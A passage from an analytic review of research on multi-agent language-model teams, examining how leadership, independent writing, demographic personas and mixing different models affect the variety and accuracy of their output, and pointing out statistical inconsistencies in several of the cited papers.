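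The ratio has no natural meaning. Each score describes 50 proposals from 50 separate discussions, so the maximum score is 50 however many agents take part, and there is no reason to expect one more distinct proposal for each extra agent. More than doubling the team size made the proposals about 7% more varied, a poor return on the extra computation.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, also found no benefit from larger teams. Five people rated 4,541 ideas by agent teams without knowing their source. Teams of six scored slightly lower than teams of three, but the difference was not significant. The same was true of human teams, and the raters found the human teams' ideas much less creative than the agents'.

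### Does authority make agents agree?

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the structure of the discussion. They argue that agents defer to senior or expert members, exchange too many messages, and agree before exploring alternatives.

In the leader-led transcripts, collaborators seemed to agree more often than they challenged one another. A collaborator opened a turn with a phrase such as "Building on" or "Excellent point" in about 61% of sessions, while phrases such as "I disagree" appeared in fewer than 1%. In one discussion of neuroscience, the leader assigned one collaborator the uses of brain imaging and the other its limits. Neither suggested another direction, and the final title combined brain imaging with treatments for memory and decision-making disorders. By contrast, in a junior team's discussion of causal reasoning, a student persona immediately asked how researchers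 can check their assumptions when they don't know the true causes, a question nobody had raised.

However, the prompts told the collaborators to follow the leader's assignments and build on others' ideas, so their deference can't show that agents naturally defer to authority.

The pooled scores also fit this account poorly. Leader-led teams were the second most varied of the five, ahead of teams with no roles. The interdisciplinary team, which has three experts of equal standing and no leader, was the least varied.

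A further experiment separated the effect of seniority from that of hierarchy. It used teams without a leader, made up of either senior or junior personas, and gave them either directive ("focus on X") or exploratory prompts. Within topics, senior teams had an average Vendi score of 3.02 and junior teams 2.89, so the senior teams' ideas were slightly more varied. The tone of the prompt made no significant difference. Chen and colleagues infer that expertise narrows ideas only when combined with hierarchy.

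The experiment shows that a senior label doesn't by itself make ideas narrower. No team had a leader, so the experiment doesn't show that hierarchy narrows ideas. It also weakens the main result, because the advantage of junior personas reversed under a slightly different set-up.

The comparison that does test leadership depends on an unreliable baseline. Leader-led teams scored 2.29 for variety within topics, against 3.09 for teams without roles, and the gap persisted when the models' output was made more or less random. But another comparison in the same paper implies that teams without roles scored about 1.66, which would mean that a leader broadens ideas instead of narrowing them. The 1.66 figure matches the score of a different model, GPT-5.1, in another experiment, so the paper may have mixed up two sets of results.

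The most varied, second most varied and least varied teams kept their ranks when a different embedding model calculated the scores. Interdisciplinary teams lost less variety when their agents ran on different language models, which suggests that sharing one model caused part of the loss.

### Writing separately and splitting into subgroups

People in brainstorming groups lose ideas while waiting for others to finish. The nominal group technique was designed to prevent this by having everyone write down ideas alone before any discussion. Chen and colleagues adapted it for agents. In the first round, each agent writes without access to the others' text. The second and third rounds are open discussion, the leader joins in the fourth, and the team writes its proposal in the fifth.

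In the subgroup method, a program randomly divides the agents into new small groups each round. Agents see only what their own groups have written. A leader then reads the last few rounds and writes the proposal.

Early in the discussion, separate writing produced more varied contributions than ordinary discussion. Its effect on the final proposals was mixed, as the Vendi scores within topics show:

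| Team | Ordinary discussion | Separate writing first | Taking turns, whole history visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, interdisciplinary | 1.66 | 2.53 | 2.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3, without roles | 1.66 or 3.09 | 2.67 | 3.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3, all-junior | 2.75 | 2.20 | 2.24 |

With GPT-5.1, separate writing raised the score by about half compared with ordinary discussion. With DeepSeek-V3, the result for teams without roles depends on which baseline is correct, and junior teams produced less variety when they wrote separately. Separate writing never scored higher than the format in which agents take turns and see everything the others have written. That format has the densest communication of the three, so its lead contradicts the claim that dense communication makes the variety of ideas collapse. Chen and colleagues conclude that methods which preserve independence "consistently yield higher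 diversity", but their figures don't show a consistent gain.

One possible reason is that separate writing protects variety within a discussion, while the Vendi score measures variety between discussions. Three copies of a model working alone may each write down the model's most typical ideas, and do the same in the next run. A chain of replies can lead to different ideas each time. If so, separate writing suits teams whose members have different knowledge, unlike agents that share a model.

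Disagreement lasted longer in subgroups. In the second half of the discussion, they had the highest share of turns that a judge model rated as real criticism (at least 7 out of 10). This doesn't establish that their final proposals were more varied. For o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, subgroups reduced variety, although that comparison also mixed different personas. The paper's detailed quality scores cover the kinds of team but not the discussion formats, so it is unclear how much, if at all, these formats lower quality.

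Some evidence from Hu and colleagues suggests that working without discussion makes teams much less creative with some models and only slightly less with others. GPT-4.1 teams that wrote and rated ideas without discussion had an average creativity score of 0.212, below the 0.253 of a single agent. The best discussion format, in which agents repeatedly propose a new idea and compare it with the existing ones, scored 0.308. Teams using o3, a reasoning model, scored 0.322 without discussion and 0.343 in that format.

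### When discussion narrows ideas

Early agreement is also common in agent teams outside proposal writing. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted records of agent discussions by type of failure. Of the 2,677 records in which a group settled on its answer in a flawed way, 1,913 showed premature consensus, where agents followed one another without checking the answer.

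In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) measured how quickly models converge by simulating 7,500 discussions in which two, three or five models chose a short label for the theme of an online comment. Over successive rounds, the labels became more similar in wording and the models used more confident language. In groups of three and five, the labels also varied along fewer independent directions of meaning, with the sharpest drop after the first exchange of messages. Pairs changed little. Convergence is less worrying in labelling than in a search for new ideas, because agreement is partly the purpose of labelling. Still, the timing suggests that any protection for independent ideas has to come before agents read each other's work.

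When people take ideas from a single source, their individual work can improve while the collection becomes less varied, as happened with the interdisciplinary teams. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors, some with ideas from a language model. The metaphors of those who received ideas were rated higher individually but were more alike as a set. Their average similarity to the centre of the set rose from 0.421 to 0.457 for native speakers and from 0.398 to 0.451 for non-native speakers. When the model only refined and explained the writers' own metaphors, the sets stayed about as varied as without AI.

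Dong and Yakura also had models write as personas based on the real participants. Every simulated set was less varied than every human one, even when the personas wrote in the participants' native languages. In the main comparison, the most varied simulated set had 75.3% of the variety of the people who wrote without AI.

Discussion can also make ideas more varied. In *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation*, Ueda, Hirota and colleagues (2025) generated 7,000 research ideas and measured the share that remained after a filter removed near-duplicates. The share was 69% for a single agent without criticism, 77% after one cycle of self-criticism and revision, and 86% after four. Adding more critics in parallel helped only slightly, and the share peaked at 80% with three critics.

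In the study, when the agent that proposed and revised ideas had a specialist persona, such as a physicist who works on AI, 81% of ideas were distinct, but a judge model rated its best ideas slightly below the baseline's. When only the critic was a specialist, the judge rated the best ideas slightly higher than the baseline's, and variety did not improve. No people rated the ideas. The filter detects only close copies, so 86% distinct does not mean that the ideas covered a wide range.

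The difference from Chen and colleagues' teams may arise because Ueda and colleagues' system keeps ideas separate, so revising them after criticism can make them more different. A team that has to merge its discussion into one proposal discards most of its alternatives. Hu and colleagues also found that ideas scored higher when the conversation ranged widely than when it stayed on one theme, though this is a correlation and concerns the quality of single ideas.

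Their result on personas is another reason not to expect variety from descriptions alone. In teams running on GPT-4.1, overall creativity was similar whether agents had different personas, identical personas or none. Teams with personas produced more useful but less novel ideas than teams without them, whether or not the personas differed. The descriptions came from real participants and emphasized creative styles, so the result may not hold for disciplines.

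Designers can also aim for variety directly. *AI for Auto-Research* describes a method that searches with a population of candidate hypotheses to avoid settling in one narrow region. This method aims for variety across the set from the start, whereas a mixed team increases variety only if its discussions produce different ideas.

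## Agent teams with demographic personas

Telling an agent that it is a 70-year-old Black man indicates far less about what it should know than telling it that it is a biologist. Designers still give agents demographic personas, partly because of the claim that demographically mixed human teams do better. Muralidharan and colleagues tested whether that claim extends to agent teams and found that demographic personas made them slightly less accurate. Because the experiment changed two things at once, it supports a narrower conclusion than "diversity harms agent teams".

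### Forty-eight personas and four sets of questions

Each persona is a line or two long and specifies a gender, age, ethnicity and type of work, which gives 48 possible combinations. One begins "You are male and of age 18 to 24" and adds that the agent is White and has a blue-collar job. Every team ran on one of four open models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters and are small by current standards.

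The flat teams discussed and voted as described earlier. In the hierarchical teams, a leader wrote instructions for each member, read the answers, revised the instructions and then decided alone, even when the majority disagreed. These teams had either a leader and three subordinates or a leader, two managers and four subordinates.

The teams answered questions from four public collections:

- CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge.
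- StrategyQA needs several steps of reasoning.
- Social IQa asks about people's motives and reactions.
- Implicit Hate asks whether a post contains explicit hate, implicit hate or neither.

The experiment can't test whether mixed teams are more creative, because every question has one correct answer and an unusual answer is wrong.

For each setting, Muralidharan and colleagues chose 15 combinations of personas, five at each of their three levels of diversity. They compared these teams with a team of the same size and structure that had no personas.

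### Small losses and tables that disagree

Personas lowered accuracy by 1.35 percentage points on average in flat teams and by 0.3 in hierarchical ones. Team structure and the choice of model mattered much more. Without personas, flat teams scored 5.26 points higher than hierarchical ones, and in flat teams on CommonsenseQA the best of the four models scored 85% and the weakest 66%.

The averages hide differences between tasks. According to the main text, flat teams with personas did worse on three tasks but better at detecting hate speech, while hierarchical teams with personas did better on Social IQa. The results in the appendix differ from this account. The table shows t-values for two-round discussions. A t-value is the average difference divided by its standard error, and a positive value means the teams with personas did better.

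| Source and team | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | Social IQa | Implicit Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text, flat, 3 agents | −15.43 | −3.13 | −15.01 | 8.58 |
| Appendix, flat, 3 agents | −9.63 | 0.91 | −2.42 | 3.01 |
| Main text, hierarchical | −1.46 | −0.25 | 3.50 | −4.30 |
| Appendix, hierarchical, 4 agents | 7.49 | 17.38 | 14.46 | 7.09 |
| Appendix, hierarchical, 7 agents | 3.32 | 4.18 | −6.25 | 0.20 |

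The main text marks all 24 of its t-values as significant, but five of them, including −0.25, are between −1.5 and 1.3. A t-value has to be beyond about ±2 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the marking cannot be right.

The disagreement between the tables is more serious. In the appendix, personas helped both kinds of hierarchical team on StrategyQA and Implicit Hate, so pooling the two kinds could not produce the negative values in the main text. It is therefore uncertain whether personas helped or hurt hierarchical teams. The loss in flat teams is better supported on CommonsenseQA, where the appendix shows it at every team size, but on StrategyQA personas helped flat teams of five and seven.

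The gain on hate speech is also only weak evidence that personas help with social judgement. Flat teams of three and seven generally did better with personas, but teams of five did worse, and no theory of diversity predicts that pattern. Accuracy was also low, as flat teams without personas scored between 36% and 49%, while guessing among three equally common labels would give 33%.

### Difference, or simply having a persona

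A team with mixed personas differs from a team without personas in two ways. Its members differ from one another, and each has a persona. To separate these effects, an experimenter needs a third team whose members all have the same persona.

Suppose a team without personas scores 70%, a team with three identical personas 68.6%, and a team with mixed personas 68.7%. The mixed team scores 1.3 points lower than the team without personas, but the whole loss comes from adding personas, since mixing them raised the score by 0.1 points.

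Muralidharan and colleagues did not run the third team, but they did give personas to agents working alone, where no mixing is possible, on CommonsenseQA and Social IQa. One trait raised accuracy by 1.83 points on average and two raised it by 0.75, while three lowered it by 1.62 and all four lowered it by 0.91. The last figure is about two thirds of the loss in flat teams, but it is only a rough guide because the results varied so much (a standard deviation of 9.71 points). They also state that the level of diversity had no significant effect on accuracy among teams that all had personas. That comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of diversity.

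*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) separated the two effects in a different kind of task. Ten agents each guess a number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 47. If all ten guess 5, the total is 50, which is too high. If all ten then guess 4, the total is 40, which is too low, and identical agents can swing between the two forever. To reach 47, the agents have to guess different numbers, such as seven guessing 5 and three guessing 4.

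Personas could help here by giving each agent a reason to behave differently. With GPT-4.1, they made no significant difference to the success rate. With three of the four other models, the gains were larger than a few points:

| Model | Success without personas | Success with personas |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% |

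Riedl then checked whether groups with more varied personas did better, and found no effect of diversity or of any particular persona. He concludes that having personas matters, whatever their content. However, this was a weak test of diversity, because every group drew ten personas from the same pool of 20 and so the groups were about equally diverse. No group consisted of ten copies of one persona.

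### A judge that preferred the mixed teams

Muralidharan and colleagues also used GPT-4o to rate 2,500 conversations from 1 to 5 on comprehension, collaboration, reasoning, coherence and confidence in the final answer. Personas raised flat teams' scores on all five by 0.03 to 0.09 points and hierarchical teams' scores by 0.35 to 0.84 points. The paper's text instead describes clear gains in flat teams and marginal ones in hierarchical teams.

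Comparing only teams that had personas avoids the problem of the missing third team. Among flat teams, highly diverse ones scored 0.19 to 0.35 points above those of low diversity. Among hierarchical teams, highly diverse ones scored 0.22 to 0.47 points below less diverse ones. Mixed personas may make open discussion look better and discussion under a leader look worse.

The judge, GPT-4o, was more confident in the final answers of flat teams with personas than in those of flat teams without them (3.34 against 3.25), although the teams with personas were right less often. Its explanations credited some teams with "varied perspectives", so it may have rewarded signs of diversity for their own sake. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.42 with the average of the human raters, who themselves gave exactly the same score in a third of cases. By contrast, agents in flat teams rated their team's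 performance 0.29 points lower when they had personas.

### What a label does to a single model

If demographic personas added relevant knowledge, they should help most on questions about a particular culture. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested ten personas on questions about the Igbo, a people of Nigeria, and concluded that a persona can't supply knowledge the model lacks. Llama 3.1 8B gained between 8.1 and 12.8 points with every persona, the most with "professor", but another model lost five or six points with every persona. A persona that helps regardless of its content probably just prompts the model to answer more carefully.

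Personas can also interfere with recall. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that even expert personas lowered scores in every subject area of a large multiple-choice exam, with the shortest persona doing the least damage. Expert personas did help with some open-ended work, such as writing and extracting information. The paper suggests that a persona shifts the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. Most of the questions that Muralidharan and colleagues used are of the kind where this shift would lower accuracy.

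Personas can have a large effect in longer tasks. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2026) gave 23 personas to three models working as agents. In a strategic card game, DeepSeek-V3 scored 71.2 without a persona, 45.0 as someone "from Africa" and 77.0 as "White". Qwen3 scored lowest as "White", at 37.9, compared with 61.7 without a persona. GPT-4o-mini scored lower with each of the six racial and geographic personas than without one. On database queries and online shopping, the same personas changed scores by at most about three points.

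Cao and colleagues attribute many of these shifts to stereotypes. For example, GPT-4o-mini did worse at household planning with a male persona than with no persona, and better with a female one. But all the models' reported scores on that task are even percentages, which suggests a test of 50 tasks. If so, GPT-4o-mini completed 23 tasks with the male persona, 26 with no persona and 28 with the female persona, a difference that could be chance. Different models also gave opposite results in the card game, which fits unpredictable sensitivity to wording better than a shared stereotype. Whatever the cause, an agent's assigned race should not affect how well it plays cards.

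### Whose judgements a persona reproduces

Demographic personas make more sense when people disagree. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested them on ratings of how polite an email is, how intimate a tweet is and how offensive a Reddit comment is. It compared 43,402 ratings by 971 people whose gender, age, race and education were known with the ratings that 23 open models gave when asked to answer as a member of each group.

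They compared whole distributions because an average can hide disagreement. They measured how much of one distribution must move along the five-point scale, and how far, to produce the other. They then divided that distance by 4, the largest possible value, and subtracted the result from 1, so identical distributions score 1.

For example, two of four women rated one comment "not offensive at all", one chose the middle of the scale and one chose "very offensive". Answering as a woman, Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and almost none above the second point. The cumulative shares at the first four points of the scale are 0.50, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.75 for the women and 0.84, 0.97, 0.99 and 1.00 for the model. The gaps add up to 1.30, so the similarity is 1 − 1.30/4, or about 0.67. The four men all chose the second or third point, and the model scored 0.91 when answering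 as a man. Eight people are too few to support conclusions about men and women in general, but the example shows how a persona can replace a divided group with a single opinion.

Across all the data, the models' answers without demographic information in the prompt were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Adding a profile moved instruction-tuned models, the kind that people normally use, closer to majority groups and further from minority groups. The harm was greatest for offensiveness, and profiles that combined two traits made it worse. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, did not show this asymmetry, so Occhipinti and colleagues name that training as a possible cause.

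A team without personas is therefore not a neutral baseline. *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025) likewise found that answers without a persona were most similar to those given for middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born and Caucasian personas, among others. This is a fair reason to add other perspectives, but demographic labels seem to be a poor way to do so.

One reason may be the text models learn from. People rarely state their age and ethnicity before giving an opinion, unless the subject is age or ethnicity. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), which generally favours simulating people, warns that a demographic label may steer a model towards text such as blog posts about race or gender. *Unequal Voices* (2025) describes a result of this kind, in which models confine personas from marginalized groups to topics connected with their identity but give dominant groups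 the full range of human experience. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), a classifier could identify which group a model was portraying from its text, generally with over 90% accuracy. Portrayals were harder to tell apart when the prompt used names or an interview format.

### How agents treat one another's labels

Personas can apparently produce the "us" and "them" of human groups in AI agents. In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2025) gave pairs of agents conflicting answers to graduate-level science questions, or opposing positions on a debatable claim. They wrote the opening messages in advance and changed only the persona attached to each one, so better opening arguments could not explain differences in the outcome.

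Agents yielded more often to agents with the same persona and less often to those with male or White personas. When GPT-4o agents tried to persuade an agent without a persona, those with the "White" persona succeeded 66.4% of the time, at least 9.9 percentage points less than those with any other racial persona. Averaged over models and tasks, the most and least persuasive personas were 6.7 points apart. These biases persisted in larger groups and longer discussions.

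A label can therefore affect which answer a team adopts even when it doesn't affect the arguments. Li and colleagues told each agent to mirror the "knowledge and abilities" of its persona, which invites stereotypes, so a milder prompt might have less effect. Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that friction between perspectives caused the loss of accuracy in their flat teams. Li and colleagues' findings make that possible, but lone agents with the same four traits also lost accuracy, even though they had no teammates to disagree with.

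### Personas and the range of ideas

The strongest evidence for personas comes from tasks with no correct answer. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each and gave GPT-4o the same request 99 times. They sorted each idea by the area of fitness, the psychological need and the form of the product, which allows 810 combinations. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations and the model's covered 89.

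When each run had its own randomly chosen persona, the model also covered 208. Personas of famous fitness entrepreneurs raised the figure only to 164. Deng and colleagues argue that a persona works as a "sampling cue" that starts each run in a different part of what the model has learned. Entrepreneurs are often mentioned together, so their names start the runs in nearby parts.

The personas increased variety between runs but made each run more repetitive. Each new idea added an average of 0.88 new categories with a random persona and 1.02 without one. The model repeated itself less when told to list short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and then write out the ideas. With this instruction, 83 runs with personas covered 240 combinations, compared with 196 for 83 people.

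Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models and found the same ranking of conditions. When given no persona, one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced first ideas that were even more alike than GPT-4o's. This suggests that better models alone will not solve the problem.

Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, chose sets of personas to be as different from one another as possible. On a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, their best method produced answers that were 78.8% more varied than those from a prompt without personas and, as scored by a model judge, 26.1% more original. In contrast to Riedl's results, sets of personas that were further apart produced more widely spread answers, possibly because diversity varied far more among these sets than among Riedl's groups.

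These results come from separate answers that were not discussed or merged. In the study by Hu and colleagues, where agents discussed their ideas, personas made no overall difference to creativity. Dong and Yakura found that personas modelled on real people still produced less varied metaphors than those people did. Deng and colleagues avoided the embedding measures usually used in such comparisons, because those measures can score varied wording as varied meaning. They measured only variety, so some of the extra combinations may be poor products.

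The personas that widened the range of ideas went beyond demographics. Deng and colleagues' personas included a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding and a prize-winning ink chemist. None of these studies tested whether gender, age and ethnicity alone would have a similar effect.

### When a demographic persona might be worth using

The main argument for demographic personas is that they are easy to use. They take one line of text, need no new model, and can make answers to questions about values less uniform. A designer who wants a quick set of possible objections to a policy might reasonably try them and check the results with real people.

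Demographic personas are much harder to defend as stand-ins for the people they describe. Occhipinti and colleagues cite evidence that a person's past ratings or stated values predict their judgements better than demographic labels do. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which personas built only from age, gender, race and political ideology matched real populations significantly worse than more detailed ones. Muralidharan and colleagues used a similarly limited set of attributes.

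Adding detail to a persona can also do harm if the detail is irrelevant. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that names and favourite colours often lowered performance, even in the largest models it tested. Gender and ethnicity are usually just as irrelevant to a factual question. For a team that has to produce varied research ideas, the available evidence gives more reason to vary the agents' work, interests and experience than their demographic labels.

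## Teams built from different language models

Unlike teams whose agents differ only in persona, mixed-model teams combine agents that were trained differently and so may know different things and make different mistakes. On one view, agents help each other only to the extent that they differ in these ways. Much of the apparently strong evidence for mixing models depends on what researchers compared the mixed teams with.

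### How shared mistakes cancel the gain from voting

Suppose three voters answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If the three always give the same answer, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and adding a hundred more voters who also give that answer would not improve it. If they vote identically on half the questions and independently on the rest, the majority is right 74.2% of the time.

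Majority voting can lower accuracy even when voters make independent mistakes. If each of three voters is right 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time, because voting favors the more common answer, here the wrong one.

Unequal skill can also eliminate the gain. If one voter is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, well below the best voter alone. When the two weaker voters outvote the strong one, the strong one is four times as likely to be right as they are (0.9 × 0.4² = 0.144 against 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.036).

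### Two different agents against sixteen identical ones

Yang and colleagues built a theory of agent teams around this problem. In their theory, each question starts with some uncertainty about the right answer, and the agents' messages can at most remove all of it. An "effective channel" is one independent source of evidence, so two agents with nearly identical reasoning count as only one.

If each channel reveals any piece of evidence with probability α, then K channels leave on average at most (1 − α)^K of the uncertainty. With α = 0.3, this limit is 70% for one channel, 49% for two, 24% for four and 6% for eight. Sixteen near-identical agents that amount to two channels would have the same 49% limit, however much computation they use. The formula assumes that channels are independent and equally informative, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real agents may depend on one another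 in more complicated ways.

They tested the idea with three small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Teams of 2 to 16 agents answered questions from seven datasets covering school mathematics, science, formal logic, medicine, common sense and popular misconceptions. The agents either voted once or debated for four rounds. The table shows average accuracy after debate, and voting gave the same pattern.

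| Team | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Accuracy with that many agents | Best accuracy at any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical agents | 16 | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Different personas | 12 | 66.1% | 66.1% |
| Different models | 4 | 66.3% | 71.3% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 67.9% | 77.4% |

The paper's best-known claim, that 2 diverse agents can match or exceed 16 identical ones, comes from the last row. Personas such as "expert mathematician" and "careful logician" added less than a point in same-model teams but about six points in mixed-model teams. The theory doesn't explain why personas matter so much more when the models also differ.

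The 65.5% for identical agents is an average over the three models, not the score of the best one. A team of two can include at most two of the three models, so it may beat that average just by leaving out the weakest.

Yang and colleagues compared the mixture with the best single model on the formal logic questions and reported that the mixture led by up to 14 points, but only for debate. The table also includes voting results, taken from their full results for each model. All the agents had personas.

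| Agents | Best single model, voting | Mixture, voting | Best single model, debate | Mixture, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.2% | 48.4% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| 4 | 54.0% | 52.4% | 44.4% | 53.2% |
| 8 | 52.4% | 55.6% | 38.9% | 53.2% |
| 12 | 54.0% | 57.9% | 42.9% | 54.8% |
| 16 | 54.8% | 54.0% | 46.8% | 51.6% |

Under voting, the mixture leads by 1.6 points on average, which is about two questions on a test of 126. Its lead in debate is large because debating lowered the single models' scores. Eight copies of Llama scored 35.7% by debating but 52.4% by voting, which is within one question of the mixture's debate score. Choosing the best single model after seeing the results slightly overstates its performance, so the mixture may have a small real advantage, but one far below 14 points.

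In a further test of commercial OpenAI models on the same questions, personas raised GPT-5 mini's scores from 0–6% to 35–55%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the near-zero scores suggest that the model's answers were in the wrong format, and the improvement provides little evidence about diversity.

### Varied wording is not varied evidence

Yang and colleagues propose K*, which estimates the number of effective channels without knowing the right answers. It applies the same calculation as the Vendi score to the agents' written answers. The correlation between K* and accuracy was about 0.4, but it fell to 0.23 with a different embedding model.

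The results on science questions show why the link is weak. When agents voted, personas alone made the text more varied and raised K* from 1.20 to 1.35, but they raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. Using different models raised K* only to 1.25 but raised accuracy by 2.5 points.

Yang and colleagues argue that only variety among the correct answers helps. K* calculated on correct answers alone, together with team size and type, explained 39% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 21% for K* calculated on all answers. But part of this link is automatic, because K* rises with the number of correct answers even when they are all equally similar. If any two correct answers have a similarity of 0.95, two correct answers give a K* of 1.12 and eight give 1.30. A team with more correct agents therefore tends to have a higher K* even if they all reason alike.

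### Different companies, same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how independent language models' mistakes are by measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The study used two public collections of multiple-choice results, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions.

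In the smaller collection of models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In the larger collection, where most questions have ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

This agreement shrinks the benefit of voting. Suppose three models each answer 40% of a set of hard four-option questions correctly, independently of one another, and the team breaks three-way ties at random. If two models that are both wrong choose the same option a third of the time, the team is right 44.8% of the time. If they do so 60% of the time, the team is right 41.0% of the time, and its gain over a single model falls from 4.8 percentage points to 1. The real gain could be smaller, because models also tend to miss the same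 questions.

Choosing models from different companies seems to reduce shared errors only slightly. In the smaller collection, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often than two models of similar accuracy from different companies. An increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with a rise of more than 5 points in this agreement. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two.

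Errors in the answer key may explain part of the trend with accuracy. Both collections use questions from the MMLU benchmark, which contains enough mistakes that other researchers have published a corrected subset. When two strong models give the same "wrong" answer, both may be right, which would make strong models' mistakes look more alike than they are. Even so, the pattern is a reason for caution in applying results from small open models to today's strongest ones, whose mistakes may overlap more.

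Shared mistakes also affect models used as judges. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The judge gave too much credit to models weaker than itself, because both often chose the same wrong answer. It sometimes gave much more undue credit to models from its own company. A study that scores agent teams with a model judge may therefore favour teams whose members resemble the judge.

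### Several answers from the best model

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for combining models. In its method, several models answer a request and other models then combine the answers, in one or more layers. A mixture of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni. In this test, a model judge compares answers to everyday requests with reference answers.

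Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, a different group from the Li and colleagues who studied persona labels, asked whether the benefit came from mixing models or simply from combining several answers. Their alternative, Self-MoA, takes several answers from the single best model. The answers differ because the program picks words partly at random. On AlpacaEval 2.0, they gave six answers to the same combining model in each case:

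| Source of the answers | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Strongest model, one answer, not combined | 53.1% |
| Six different models, one answer each | 59.1% |
| Strongest model, six answers | 65.7% |

Combining answers from six different models beat the strongest model alone, but combining six answers from one model did better. This is probably because the six models' individual win rates averaged 37%, so the mixture gave the combining model much weaker answers to work with. Wang and colleagues had earlier got different results when they took all the answers from one model. Li and colleagues suspect that test used a weaker model.

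They then tested three models, one that excelled at general knowledge, one at understanding code and one at mathematics. In each subject, six answers from the specialist beat all 13 mixtures they tried. In mathematics, even a single answer from the specialist beat every mixture, scoring 69.6% against 67.6% for the best mixture.

Across more than 70 combinations of models, Li and colleagues found that the final score rose with both the average quality of the models and the variety of their answers, measured by the Vendi score. One standard deviation of quality had 1.4 to 3.2 times the effect of one standard deviation of variety, depending on the subject.

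### When each side wins

Mixing models is most likely to help when they are about equally strong. Li and colleagues started by combining 30 answers from Qwen2-7B to general-knowledge questions. Adding answers from Llama-3.1-8B, which was just as accurate, raised the score by about 2 points. Adding answers from a coding model that was about 5 points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5 points. A mixture of equally strong models can still score below a single model. With six answers in total, an even mixture of Qwen and Llama scored 70.7%, while six answers from Llama alone scored 71.3%.

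A mixture can also help when nobody knows in advance which model suits the question. Li and colleagues pooled the three subjects and compared the mixtures with repeated answers from the model that was best on average. Two of the 13 mixtures scored higher than that model, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. A system that could identify each question's subject and send it to the right specialist scored 2.7 to 3.8 points more than the best mixture.

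Using one model for every agent is better when that model is clearly stronger than the others. It is also safer when the agents must settle on an answer by discussion. The mixed-model teams that Pappu and colleagues tested performed worse than their best member, even when they knew which agent was the expert.

These conditions largely explain why Yang and colleagues' findings differ from Li and colleagues'. Yang and colleagues used three small models, and their main comparison measured mixtures against the average of the three, which favours mixtures. Li and colleagues compared mixtures with the best available model, which is the relevant comparison for someone choosing what to run.

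### Similar models cooperate, dissimilar ones vary more

Accuracy is a poor test of whether mixing models helps a team that has to produce ideas, because an unusual answer no longer counts as a mistake. Potter and colleagues studied whether pairs of models with different internal representations produce more varied work. They fed both models in a pair the same texts and recorded the numbers each model computes internally at every layer. They then used centered kernel alignment to score, from 0 to 1, how closely the two models match in which texts they represent as similar.

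The scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.92. The highest was for a model paired with itself, and it was below 1 because the average includes pairs of layers that do not match. The lowest was for two versions of Google's Gemma 3 that differ in size, so models from the same company are not reliably alike on this measure.

In one of the cooperation games, a model picked a secret word and gave a one-word hint, and its partner tried to guess the word. The most similar pair made about 66% more correct guesses than the least similar pair, according to the fitted trend. Similar pairs also earned more in games about sharing money.

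To test novelty, both models in a pair brainstormed on a writing task, such as a haiku about a whale and a walnut tree. Each then wrote its own version after reading both sets of ideas. Each pair produced ten outputs per task, and a classifier counted how many were distinct. For the haiku, the fitted trend implies that the most similar pair would write nearly three fewer distinct poems out of ten than the least similar pair. The trend had the same direction in all four writing tasks but was not always statistically significant. Quality scores from another model showed no clear trend with similarity.

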